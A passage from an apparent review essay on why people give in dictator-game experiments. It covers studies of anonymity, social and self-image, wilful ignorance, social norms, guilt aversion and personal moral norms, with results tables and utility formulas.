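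The double-blind instructions differed from the usual ones in more than secrecy. Forsythe and colleagues had told each pair that the $10 was "provisionally allocated" to both of them, which suggests that the recipient has some claim to it. Hoffman and colleagues told the dictator to decide how many bills and slips to put in an envelope. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, compared the average gifts in these experiments with those in their own:

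| Experiment, with $10 to divide | Could the experimenter see who gave what? | Dictators | Average gift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forsythe and colleagues | Yes | 24 | $2.33 |
| Hoffman and colleagues: dictator is a "seller" who sets a price | Yes | 24 | $2.67 |
| Hoffman and colleagues: seller who won the role in a quiz | Yes | 24 | $1.25 |
| Hoffman and colleagues: double-blind | No | 36 | $0.92 |
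| Hoffman and colleagues: simpler double-blind | No | 41 | $1.05 |
| Bolton and colleagues: four versions combined | In three of the four | 110 | $1.35 |

Dictators who had won their role in a quiz gave only $1.25, even though the experimenter could see their choices. So gifts can be almost as low without secrecy as with it.

To isolate the effect of secrecy, Bolton and colleagues kept the instructions nearly the same and changed whether the experimenter could see the choice. In the ordinary version, the dictator picked a card showing how to divide the money, and the experimenter came round and paid her. In the double-blind version, she put the recipient's share in a small unmarked box and dropped the box into a bin with everyone else's. They found no sign that secrecy reduced giving.

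This test also has limits. The ordinary version had only 27 dictators, and about 56% of them gave nothing, so there was less giving for secrecy to reduce than in most experiments. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) provide broader evidence in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*. They made the same change in anonymity in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games and found no significant effect in any of them.

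Double-blind procedures can also make participants doubt that the recipient exists. *Some doubts about measuring self-interest using dictator experiments* (Frohlich and colleagues, 2001) found such doubts among participants. A dictator who suspects that her envelope will go back to the experimenter has little reason to put money in it, however much she cares about other people. Secrecy might therefore reduce giving even if nobody had been trying to look good.

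The best evidence on the other side comes from *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited* (Franzen and Pointner, 2012), which used randomised response, a technique from surveys about embarrassing subjects. A chance device sometimes determines a person's answer, so nobody can tell whether an answer was her own. Across two experiments with 290 participants, giving almost disappeared.

The results may conflict because the two methods hide different things. In Bolton and colleagues' double-blind version, a recipient who opens an empty box doesn't know who left it empty but does know that somebody chose to. Randomised response also hides whether anyone chose to give nothing. The people who paid to leave the dictator game also seemed to care whether the recipient would know what had happened, although she would never know who they were. If this is right, giving depends little on what the experimenter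 sees and more on what the recipient can infer. Hoffman and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation very well, because gifts stayed about as low when they removed the blank envelopes.

### Letting chance take the blame

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, began with the puzzle that many dictators give exactly half but few give slightly less. In the curved version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a very small gap hardly bothers a dictator, so she should keep a little more than half. The linear version can explain the pattern, but only because in that version the first cent of inequality bothers her as much as any other.

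Andreoni and Bernheim's explanation is that people also like others to think them fair. They use this formula:

U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½)

Here x is the share of the money the dictator gives, m is how fair her audience thinks she is, and t is how much she really cares about fairness. F rises with the money she keeps and with m. G is highest when she gives half.

A very fair-minded dictator would like to show that she is fairer than everyone else, but giving more than half would also be unequal. So she gives half, and so do somewhat less fair-minded people who want the audience to think they are as fair as she is. Hardly anyone gives 48%, because it would save a dictator very little money and mark her as less fair. If people instead wanted to look as generous as possible, some should give well over half, which is rare.

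If this is right, people should stop giving half once the audience can attribute a low gift to chance. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 59 dictators at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who each had $20 to divide. At the end, everyone in the room would learn who the dictators and recipients were and how much each had received. In some rounds, the split could instead be random, with the recipient equally likely to get a fixed low amount or all but that amount. Dictators chose only when the split wasn't random, so they knew that the decision was theirs, but the audience couldn't tell.

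The low amount was $0 for some dictators and $1 for others:

| Low amount | Probability that chance decides | Gave half | Gave $0 | Gave $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0% | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| $0 | 50% | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| $1 | 0% | 69% | 17% | 3% |
| $1 | 75% | 34% | 10% | 48% |

The $1 gifts are the most revealing, because a selfish dictator would do better to give nothing and someone who wanted to help would surely give more than a twentieth of the money. When the low amount that chance might give was $0 instead of $1, nobody gave $1 at any probability. Those who gave $1 when chance might have done so apparently did it so that the small gift could be blamed on chance.

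Distributional preferences can't explain the change, because the dictator's choice affected both payoffs in the same way whether or not chance might have made that choice for her. Self-image isn't an obvious explanation either, since she knew what she had done.

This experiment put dictators in front of a real audience, so it can't show how many people give for the sake of their image in an anonymous game. When chance played no part, 57% to 69% of dictators gave half, compared with 17% in Engel's collection of dictator games. About three in ten still gave half when they could have hidden a much smaller gift.

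### Real audiences and pictures of eyes

Other experiments confirm that people give more when others can see how much they give. Fehr and Charness describe a one-shot public goods game by Rege and Telle (2004), in which everyone put a contribution in an envelope and carried it to a box at the front of the room. On average, people contributed 34% of their money when the envelopes stayed sealed, and 68% when each person had to open her envelope, count the money and write the amount on a blackboard.

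In a study by Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), participants earned donations for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys. They worked much harder when others would learn how they had done. Paying them as well weakened this effect, as image theories predict. An onlooker can't tell whether a paid participant is working for the charity or for herself, so her effort does less for her image.

Some researchers have suggested that people react to signs of being watched even when nobody is there. Haley and Fessler (2005) found that dictators gave more when the computer screen displayed a pair of stylised eyes. But a 2013 meta-analysis by Nettle and colleagues found that eyes made people more likely to give something without raising the average gift, and two larger meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found no reliable effect on either. The eye studies are therefore weak evidence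 that dictators in ordinary experiments give because they unconsciously feel watched.

### How can someone impress herself?

A dictator who is sure that nobody will ever know what she did might still want to think of herself as generous. But if she gives only to feel generous, she presumably knows that she isn't.

Economists have answered it with a theory of signalling. Fehr and Charness give a simplified version of a formula by Bénabou and Tirole (2006), which starts with ordinary social image:

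U = v·a − C(a) + μ·E(v|a)

Here a is how much she gives, C(a) is what it costs her, and v is how much she values giving for its own sake. Other people can't observe v, and E(v|a) is their average estimate of it after seeing her give a. The number μ (mu) is larger when more people can see her choice and when she cares more about what they think.

Suppose people can either give $3 or keep it, and that giving is worth $0 to a third of them, $2 to another third and $4 to the rest. If nobody can see the choice, only the $4 group gives. Now suppose everyone can see it and μ is one half. If the $2 and $4 groups both give, observers will conclude that giving is worth $3 on average to people who give and nothing to people who don't. Giving therefore raises observers' estimate by $3, which is worth $1.50 to the giver. The $2 group was $1 short of wanting to give, so it now gives, while the $0 group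 still keeps the money.

The same formula works for self-image if the observer is the person herself at a later time. She may remember that she gave $3 but forget how she felt about it, and then judge her generosity much as a stranger would. Here μ depends on how likely she is to forget her motives and how much she will care whether she is a generous person. Unlike concern for social image, concern for self-image would remain even under a perfect double-blind procedure.

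Carlson and colleagues (2020) found that some people remembered being more generous than they had been, mainly those who had given less than they themselves considered fair. This supports the idea that people want to see themselves as fair, but it also suggests that some can do so without giving more money, by misremembering how much they gave.

### Choosing not to know

The best-known evidence for self-image comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006). "Moral wiggle room" means uncertainty about the consequences of a choice, which makes it easier to choose selfishly. In the simplest version of the experiment, a dictator chose between two options, knowing what both would pay. Option A paid her $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Most dictators (74%) chose the fair option, B.

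In another version, she still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but she didn't know what the recipient would get. There were two equally likely possibilities:

| Possibility | Option A (dictator, recipient) | Option B (dictator, recipient) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their interests conflict | $6, $1 | $5, $5 |
| Their interests agree | $6, $5 | $5, $1 |

She could click a box to find out which it was for free. Someone who prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for the other player should click, because she would want B in the first case and A in the second. Anyone who clicked and found that the two players' interests conflicted faced the same choice as in the simple version.

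Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, only half clicked. Three quarters of those who clicked chose B, the fair option, and everyone who hadn't clicked chose A. So only 37.5% chose fairly, about half the share who did when the consequences were plain from the start.

Purely distributional preferences can't explain why a dictator would refuse free information that could change her choice, since someone who cares only about who gets how much has no reason to refuse it. Self-image could explain the refusal. If she knowingly takes $6 and leaves a stranger with $1, she has to admit to herself that she is selfish, but if she doesn't look, she can tell herself that the stranger probably did fine.

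Grossman and van der Weele (2017) worked this out with a signalling formula like Bénabou and Tirole's. It implies three kinds of people:

- Selfish people choose A whether or not they know the consequences.
- Strong altruists click the box, and choose B if there is a conflict.
- Weak altruists choose B if the consequences are in plain view, because choosing A would damage their self-image. If they can avoid finding out, they don't click, and choose A.

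The theory works only if ignorance is a partial excuse. In the theory, choosing ignorance counts against a person, since a strong altruist would have looked, but much less than being knowingly selfish does. Fehr and Charness's review stated that the observer draws no negative conclusion from this choice, but Fehr (2025) corrected the statement in *Corrigendum*.

### Is it really about self-image?

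Later studies suggest that wilful ignorance is less common than it seemed from Dana and colleagues' result, and that self-image causes only part of it.

Grossman (2014) changed what happened if a dictator did nothing:

| Procedure | Stayed ignorant |
| --- | --- |
| She remains ignorant unless she clicks to find out | 45% |
| She must click either to find out or not to | 25% |
| She finds out unless she clicks not to | 3% |

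Fehr and Charness take this as a sign that ignorance driven by self-image isn't very robust. They are right about the behaviour, but the result is only weak evidence against the self-image theory. People who tick a box to reject the information admit much more clearly that they would rather not know than people who leave a box alone, so ticking should damage their self-image more. But laziness could explain the same pattern, because in the first procedure people stay ignorant by doing nothing.

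Exley and Kessler (2023) tested the theory more directly, in six studies with about 6,400 people. They repeated the hidden-information game but had some participants divide money between two other people, with nothing at stake for themselves. These participants had no selfishness to hide from themselves. If people avoided information only to hide their selfishness from themselves, all of these participants should have looked at it.

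Taking people's own money out of the choice reduced information avoidance by only 14% to 34%, depending on the study. If 50 people in 100 stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, between 33 and 43 would have done so when it wasn't. Exley and Kessler's further tests pointed to other reasons for staying ignorant. Some people disliked trading one person's payoff against another's, or didn't want to learn that the interests conflicted. Others were inattentive, confused or lazy.

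Not wanting bad news can even be a sign of caring about others. Fehr and Charness give the example of someone who sees a starving child on television and might change the channel because she feels for the child, without any thought of what this says about her.

The original effect was also unusually large. Vu and colleagues (2023) pooled 56 comparisons from similar experiments, with about 6,500 people in total:

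| Fair choices | Full information | Hidden information | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana and colleagues | 74% | 37.5% | 36.5 points |
| Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis | 57% | 41.4% | 15.6 points |

Exley and Kessler's results might suggest that self-image accounts for 14% to 34% of the smaller drop, or about 2 to 5 percentage points. This is a rough calculation, because they measured how often people avoided information rather than how often they then chose selfishly. Still, nearly three quarters of the fair choices remained when people had an easy excuse.

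Hidden-information experiments can't put an upper limit on how much fair behavior comes from concern for self-image, however. They show how many people stop being fair when ignorance gives them an excuse. But some people might also think less of themselves for avoiding the information, so they look at it and choose the fair option to protect their self-image. These experiments can't distinguish them from people who simply want the recipient to have the money.

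### Do excuses change the preferences that economists measure?

These results could cast doubt on studies that sort people into altruistic, inequality-averse and selfish types. If many people share only because they have no excuse to keep the money, those studies overstate how many have social preferences.

Carpenter and Robbett (2024), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, tested whether the weight people put on another person's payoff changes when they have moral wiggle room. Each participant made 45 choices between two divisions of money. The cost of helping the other person varied widely, and in many choices the participant could also pay to reduce the other's payoff. The weights estimated from these choices did not change significantly when participants had wiggle room.

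Fehr and Charness suggest that a long series of varied choices already gives people many excuses to be selfish. A person who has just declined to give up $5 so that a stranger could gain $1 can tell herself that it wasn't worth it. The plain dictator game, by contrast, has one decision and one obvious way to be nice. If they are right, an additional excuse makes little difference in the longer experiments, and the generosity that remains doesn't depend on people lacking an excuse.

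This argument gives more reason to trust the studies that use many choices, such as those by Fehr, Epper and Senn, than the plain dictator game. It implies that some of the giving in the plain dictator game could disappear once people have a good excuse not to give.

### Punishing others doesn't make people look generous

Fehr and Charness conclude that social image has strong effects when other people can see a clearly good deed, and this is well supported. They also conclude that the evidence for self-image is relatively limited. This is reasonable, but it rests mostly on experiments about avoiding information, which would miss people with the strictest consciences. Finally, they doubt that social image explains much of the giving in standard anonymous experiments, since hiding choices from the experimenter usually makes little difference. Franzen and Pointner's results are the main reason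 to be cautious about this last conclusion.

Concern for image explains giving much better than it explains unselfish behaviour that hurts someone. A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may look fair or just vindictive, and so may someone who pays to punish people who didn't contribute to a common pot.

People don't seem to expect admiration for such punishment. Rockenbach and Milinski (2011) let players in a public goods game, identified only by a number, choose whether the others would see their contributions and punishments. Players were keen to reveal high contributions but avoided revealing low contributions and punishments. In a study by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), people didn't reward someone who had punished a rule-breaker when they had the chance, whereas many people in other experiments reward those who have helped others.

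A responder might still reject a low offer because she likes to think of herself as someone who won't be pushed around. That concern for self-image would differ from the wish to be generous in Bénabou and Tirole's formula, and hidden-information experiments don't test it.

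## Do people give because they think others expect or approve of it?

A dictator who is sure that nobody will see her choice can't win anyone's approval by giving, but she may still want to do what others would approve of. People learn rules about queuing, tipping and sharing from others who praise or scold them, and many still feel uncomfortable about breaking those rules when they are alone. Such rules are injunctive norms, which are shared views about what people ought to do in a situation. Descriptive norms are what people think others actually do. Someone who wants to follow injunctive norms might give money to a stranger without caring how much the stranger ends up with or what anyone thinks of her.

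Almost any behaviour can be explained after the fact by saying it was the norm. To test whether norms explain giving, researchers have to identify the norm without looking at what dictators do.

### Paying people to guess what others approve of

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, did this by asking one group of people about the norm and having another group play the game:

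1. A rater reads about a dictator game that she never plays, with a list of everything the dictator could do.
2. She rates each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
3. The experimenters pick one action at random and pay her $5 or $10 if her rating matches the most common one in her session.
4. They score the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and take the average for each action.

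The payment gives her a reason to report what she thinks others will say, even if she disagrees with it. The average rating then enters the dictator's utility function alongside money:

U = β·x + γ·N

Here x is the money she takes home, N is the average rating of her action, and β (beta) and γ (gamma) are the weights she puts on each. (This β is unrelated to the one in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.) The recipient's payoff isn't in the formula, so it can matter only through N. Since N is a rating of the action rather than the split, two actions that lead to the same split can have different ratings.

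### When each player starts with half the money

Krupka and Weber compared two dictator games with the same possible final splits. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. To end up with $8, the dictator has to give $2 in the standard game but take $3 in the bully version.

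The 199 raters judged taking more harshly. From the choices that dictators later made, Krupka and Weber estimated a β of 0.656 and a γ of 1.858, so one point of approval is worth about $2.83 to the average dictator. Adding this to her payoff gives the value of each action in dollars:

| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Standard: rating | Standard: value | Bully: rating | Bully: value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
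| $10, $0 | −0.80 | $7.73 | −0.90 | $7.45 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | $6.75 | −0.67 | $6.10 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | $6.40 | −0.09 | $5.75 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | $7.46 | 0.93 | $7.63 |

Someone with exactly these weights keeps everything in the standard game and splits equally in the bully game. People vary, so the model predicts only that they choose an action more often when its value is higher. Equal splits should therefore be more common in the bully game than in the standard game, and splits that leave the recipient with $1 to $4 should be less common.

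To check this, Krupka and Weber had 106 other students play one of the two games double-blind. The predicted shares below follow from their formula and estimates:

| Recipient ends up with | Standard: predicted | Standard: actual | Bully: predicted | Bully: actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
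| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model correctly predicts the direction of both changes, but people reacted about twice as strongly as it predicts. It also gets the overall levels roughly right, but this is weak evidence for the model because its two weights come from these same choices. The changes between the games are a better test, since the ratings came from people who never played.

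Words alone may not produce such a difference. Eckel and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Dreber and others in which describing a dictator game as "giving" or "taking" had no effect on behaviour.

### Why taking options and exits reduce giving

The same raters judged games from earlier experiments, in which people gave less once they could take money or leave the game. They rated keeping all the money in List's game −0.75 when dictators could only give, but −0.26 when dictators could also take $1. A dictator who gives to avoid acting very inappropriately therefore has less reason to give when taking is possible.

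In the experiment by Lazear and colleagues, dictators could leave before the game and keep $10, and the recipient never heard about it. Raters gave leaving −0.07, compared with −0.82 for entering the game and keeping $10. At $2.83 a point, leaving is worth about $9.80 to the dictator ($10 minus $0.20 for the slight disapproval), far more than any choice in the game. So it makes sense that many people who would otherwise have shared chose to leave.

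If dictators have a stable taste for approval, the weight they put on it should be similar across experiments. Krupka and Weber expressed this weight as the amount a person would give up to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. It was $5.66 in their own experiment and $5.68 in Lazear and colleagues', but only $2.67 in List's, where dictators had $5 to give instead of $10. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance, but weights from the $10 games predict too much sharing in the $5 game. Krupka and Weber accept that much larger stakes would probably need different weights too.

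The method also needs new ratings for every new game. It can show that people disapprove less of keeping the money when taking is possible, but not why.

### Who follows a pointless rule?

If some people care more about norms than others, those who follow rules in one setting should also follow them in another. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, looked for a rule that people could follow without helping anyone. Participants each controlled a stick figure that walked past five red traffic lights on a screen. They started with €8 and lost 8 cents for every second they took. Each light turned green after five seconds, but they could walk on at any time. They read in the instructions that "the rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green."

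Waiting at all five lights cost a participant €2 and benefited no other participant, so someone who cares only about payoffs, whether her own or other people's, had no reason to wait. But 62.5% of participants waited at all five. Only 12.5% did when the experimenters left out the sentence about the rule to wait.

Participants then played one of four games:

| Game | Did rule-followers behave differently? |
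| --- | --- |
| Dictator | They gave somewhat more |
| Ultimatum | They insisted on higher offers as responders, but offered no more as proposers |
| Trust | They returned more, but sent no more |
| Public goods | They kept contributing, but only when grouped with other rule-followers |

(The trust and public goods games lasted several rounds, so some of the behaviour in them may have been strategic.)

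This pattern fits the theory fairly well. Players can't gain money by rejecting an offer, returning money or giving as a dictator, so these choices should depend on how much they care about norms. Proposers in the ultimatum game and first movers in the trust game have a selfish reason to be generous, so even people who ignore norms may send a lot. The ultimatum result also extends the explanation to unselfish behaviour that hurts someone, because a norm can call for rejecting a low offer as well as for sharing.

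The public goods result makes it less likely that the traffic-light task simply identifies kind people. In groups formed without regard to the task, those who had waited longer at the lights didn't contribute more. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think the norm in this game is to contribute as long as others do, so rule-followers stop contributing when others in their group don't.

The evidence about dictators is weak, however. Among 67 of them, the correlation between waiting time and giving was only 0.19, which was borderline significant. The seven who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the seven who waited least, but these are small groups.

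It is also unclear what the task measures. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, attribute rule-following to respect for rules, incentives, social expectations and social preferences, and only the first is a taste for rules as such. Participants may also have waited because the experimenter told them to. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that this is an experimenter demand effect, since in their view people obey experimenters because they care about norms. They may be right, but a wish to obey the experimenter is a much less interesting explanation of generosity than a norm of sharing.

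### Does it help to tell dictators what others think?

A more direct test is to change what dictators know about the norm. In *Social and Moral Norms in Allocation Choices in the Laboratory*, Schram and Charness (2013) gave some dictators advice from fellow participants who had no money at stake. Some dictators chose in private, and others knew that their choices would become public. If people like to do what others approve of, the advice should affect their choices even in private.

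According to Capraro and Perc, dictators who received advice gave more when others would see their choices, but not significantly more when they chose in private. *Inducing Social Norms in Laboratory Allocation Choices*, the journal version, concludes that choices depend on the combination of being observed and sharing an understanding of what to do.

This is the most important evidence against norms as an explanation of anonymous giving. It suggests that people follow injunctive norms mainly to avoid disapproval. Norms would then be part of the social image explanation, because a dictator would use them to judge what her audience will think of her.

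But the result doesn't rule out that dictators want to do what others would approve of, even in private. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, 97% of raters called an equal split appropriate, so dictators may already know the norm and learn little from advice. Advice could still matter in public if dictators learn from it what standard the people watching will apply. To show that norms don't matter in private, an experiment would have to change what dictators believe about the norm and find that their private giving stayed the same.

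### A different norm for each recipient

Norms might also explain why people give more to charities than to students. Eckel and colleagues had 710 students at Rice University divide $20 with a first-year student, with someone from their own year, and with a charity providing Covid-19 relief in India. After each decision, the students rated all the possible gifts using Krupka and Weber's method.

| Recipient | Average gift | Most common gift | Rating of giving half | Rating of giving everything |
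| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year student | $6.54 | $10 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Student from own year | $6.44 | $10 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Charity | $11.60 | $20 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

In each case, the most common gift was also the highest rated. But the norm formula doesn't easily explain gifts of more than half to another student, which cost the giver more and are rated lower than an equal split. About 11% of people gave more than half to a first-year student.

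Eckel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show that norms caused the giving. People in a pandemic need money more than a fellow student does. Someone who cares about need would give more to the charity and also think it more appropriate to do so, even if she had no interest in following norms.

Descriptive norms also seem to matter. Eckel and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Frey and Meier (2004) told students what share of others had contributed to two university funds. Students gave more when the figure was 64% than when it was 46%. They may have wanted to do what others did, or taken the higher figure as a sign that the funds were worth supporting. An anonymous dictator usually has no such information, so she has to guess what others give.

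### Living up to expectations

Dictators may also give because they dislike letting down a recipient who expects money. This motive, called guilt aversion, could explain why some dictators paid to leave the game. Unlike a norm-follower, a guilt-averse dictator who thinks the recipient expects only $1 will give no more than $1, even if everyone would approve of an equal split.

People do tend to give more when they think the other person expects more. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) in which one player could return a lost wallet and its owner could then reward her. Owners who thought that finders expected a larger reward gave a larger one. But this doesn't show that the expectation caused the reward, because there are at least three other explanations:

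- An owner who plans to give a lot may assume that most people do, and that finders therefore expect it.
- She may decide first, and then report a belief that makes her decision look sensible. Experimenters usually ask about beliefs after the choice.
- A norm of rewarding finders could raise both the reward and what everyone expects.

One solution is to ask recipients what they expect and tell the dictators. The experimenters then know what each dictator believes, and the dictator's own generosity can't have produced the belief. Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) used this method and found no sign that people were more generous when the other player expected more. According to Fehr and Charness, one later study also found no relationship, but two others using the method did.

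Telling dictators what recipients expect has its own problems. A dictator who learns that the recipient expects $5 may conclude that $5 is the norm. She may also suspect that the recipient named a high figure to get more money.

Ederer and Stremnitzer (2017) avoided these problems by using chance to vary players' expectations. In their game, one player could trust another, who might then get an opportunity to share the proceeds. Both learned whether the probability of this opportunity was five in six or one in six. The first player expected more when the probability was high, and the second player knew this. Sharing cost the second player the same amount in either case.

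Higher expectations led to more sharing only when the second player had promised to share. They made no difference if she had sent no message or had just chatted. Dictators in the plain game haven't promised anything, so this is evidence against guilt aversion as a major reason for their gifts. It is not conclusive, because the games are quite different, and because in the experiment where dictators could pay to leave, they seemed to care what recipients would know. Guilt aversion also can't explain why people reject low offers, since it never gives anyone a reason to reduce another person's payoff.

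### Do norms cause the giving, or just describe it?

Krupka and Weber considered whether their raters might just be reporting what they thought dictators do. This seems unlikely, because nearly all the raters called an equal split appropriate, but only about 15% of dictators in the standard game chose it. The ratings also don't seem to depend on a person's role. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings.

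The ratings appear to measure approval, but it is harder to establish that approval causes giving. Capraro and Perc suspect that the two may only be correlated. Krupka and Weber changed the game, which changed both the ratings and the giving, but they never changed the norm on its own, so something else that changed with the game could have caused the difference in giving.

One such possibility is Breitmoser and Vorjohann's theory, in which people care how others do relative to a reference point. Leaving a recipient with $2 is a loss to her if she started with $5, but a gain if she started with nothing. A dictator who cares about her may therefore choose an equal split more often in the bully game. Raters may disapprove of taking for the same reason.

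A norm of sharing may also exist because people care about each other. Raters could hardly agree that leaving a stranger with nothing is inappropriate unless they thought it mattered whether she got any money. In that case, norms and social preferences would be partly the same explanation. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue the reverse, that people seem to care about others' payoffs because they follow norms that happen to favour sharing. Both could be true, since people may absorb a norm so thoroughly that it becomes a preference. Fehr and Charness say that very little is known about how this happens, and that few studies measure norms and social preferences together.

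The traffic-light task is the clearest evidence that some people will give up money to follow a rule when no other participant benefits. But behavior in that task predicted giving only weakly, and the advice experiment found no clear effect in private. Krupka and Weber's results show that approval predicts well how giving changes from one game to another, which makes a wish to follow norms a plausible motive but doesn't prove it.

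Their ratings may also measure moral beliefs rather than approval. The instructions defined an appropriate action partly as one "consistent with moral or proper social behavior". A dictator who gives because she believes it is right, and doesn't care whether others agree, would fit the ratings just as well if most people share her view.

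## Do people give because they believe it is right?

In their 2021 review, Capraro and Perc argue that people act unselfishly in one-shot anonymous games mainly because they want to follow their personal norms, meaning their own beliefs about what is right. They propose this "moral preference hypothesis" to explain giving, cooperating, returning trust, telling the truth and rejecting unfair offers. They argue partly that approval should matter little when nobody is watching, which fits Schram and Charness's finding that advice about the norm didn't clearly raise private giving.

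Their formula is:

U = v(x) + μ·P

Here x is the money she gets from an action, v(x) is how much she values that money, P is how right the action seems to her, and μ (mu) is how much she cares about doing what is right. As in Krupka and Weber's formula, the recipient's payoff can affect her choice only through the action's rating, here P.

Suppose two dictators have $10 each and a μ of 4, a dollar is worth one unit of utility, and P runs from −1 (very wrong) to 1 (very right). The first thinks people should share. The second thinks it is good to share but perfectly all right to keep a windfall:

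| Dictator | Keeping $10: P | Keeping $10: utility | Giving $5: P | Giving $5: utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −0.8 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Second | 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

One dictator gives half and another keeps everything, although both care equally about doing right. Krupka and Weber's formula would treat them alike, because it uses a shared rating of each action.

To estimate P, researchers ask people how right they personally think each action is. They then run a regression to find the weights on money and on the ratings that best predict people's choices. The weight on the ratings is the average μ. Unlike Krupka and Weber, they can't pay for accurate answers, because nobody can check what a person privately believes.

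### The same choice with two labels

The central experiment is by Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*. They recruited Americans online and had each of them choose between two ways of paying three people:

| Option | Chooser | Second person | Third person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 13 cents | 13 cents | 13 cents |
| Efficient | 15 cents | 23 cents | 13 cents |

The second option is "efficient" in the economist's sense that the total is larger. Each participant read one of two descriptions:

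- In the "give" version, everyone starts with 13 cents. The chooser can "be nice", which brings her 2 cents and the second person 10 cents, or not be nice, which leaves things as they are.
- In the "equalise" version, the three start with 15, 23 and 13 cents. The chooser can "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to restore equality, or not be nice and leave things as they are.

So the nice choice is the efficient option in the first version and the equal option in the second, but the payoffs are identical. In one of the studies, 379 people made this choice and also played an ordinary dictator game with 10 cents:

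| Version | Chose the equal option | Dictator gift: people who chose equal | Dictator gift: people who chose efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give | 9.3% | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Equalise | 49.2% | 40.1% | 18.7% |

In the "give" version, dictators who had chosen the efficient option were more generous than those who had chosen the equal one, while in the "equalise" version the reverse was true.

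Preferences that depend only on payoffs can't produce this reversal. Dictators who give because they like a larger total should favour the efficient option in both versions, and those who give because they dislike inequality should favour the equal option in both. A mixture of such people could produce a correlation between giving and either option, or no correlation, but the result should be the same in both versions.

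Capraro and Rand argue that neither option is obviously kinder, so people use the label to work out which is right. Those who care about doing right follow the label, and they also give more as dictators. When 369 other people read the instructions and said which option was morally right, 86% picked the efficient option in the "give" version and 77% picked the equal option in the "equalise" version.

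Further studies ruled out some simpler explanations:

- The word "nice" isn't essential. The correlation also reversed when the labels were "more fair" and "more generous".
- Generous people don't just prefer doing something to doing nothing. The result was the same when dictators could only take money, so that the generous choice was to leave it alone.
- People weren't using the label to guess what most others would do. Some participants learned that four out of five earlier players had chosen the equal option, but only 12% of them chose it in the "give" version, compared with 66% in the "equalise" version.

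One half of the reversal rests on only about 18 participants, who chose the equal option in the "give" version of the dictator study. They are an unusual group, since they gave up 2 cents and kept a stranger from getting 10. But with the "fair" and "generous" labels, about 30 people made the same kind of choice, and they were also less generous than the rest.

The people who followed the labels may have been following their own consciences, or they may have taken the label as a sign of what others would approve of. Capraro and Rand themselves call what they changed an "injunctive norm". So the experiment is strong evidence against purely distributional preferences, but it doesn't separate personal norms from social ones.

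### Would you rather "steal" or "not boost"?

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, changed a single word in an extreme dictator game, in which the dictator either kept 50 cents or let the other person have all of it. Some of the 567 participants chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "give" and "don't give", and so on. Capraro and Vanzo report the highest and lowest figures below, and the other four follow from their regressions:

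| Word in the instructions | Let the other person have the money |
| --- | --- |
| Boost | 5% |
| Give | about 9% |
| Donate | about 12% |
| Demand | about 15% |
| Take | about 15% |
| Steal | 29.5% |

Another 221 people then rated how right or wrong each action was. The further apart the ratings of the two options were, the more often players had let the other person have the money. Because the raters hadn't played the game, they can't have been justifying their own choices.

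The effect comes mostly from "steal", the only word whose results differed significantly from those of all the others, and about 70% of the dictators who saw it still took the money. "Steal" also implies that the money already belongs to the other person, so it may have changed who dictators thought owned the money as well as how bad taking it sounded.

Wording also affects people who reject low offers in the ultimatum game. In *Costly punishment in the ultimatum game evokes moral concern*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) told some responders that they could "reject the proposer's offer" and others that they could "reduce the proposer's payoff". Both actions had the same effect on the two players' money. According to Capraro and Perc's summary, responders demanded more when the word was "reject", and people judged reducing someone's payoff to be morally worse than rejecting an offer.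 This is useful evidence for the hypothesis because warm glow and a wish to look generous don't easily explain why people turn down money.

### Telling the truth when a lie would help everyone

Capraro and Perc extend the hypothesis to honesty. In the sender-receiver game, the sender knows a fact and reports it, truthfully or falsely, to the receiver. Whether the report is true determines both players' payoffs. In one version, lying makes both players better off by the same amount. Anyone who cares only about payoffs should then lie, whether she is selfish, altruistic or inequality averse, but a significant proportion of people tell the truth.

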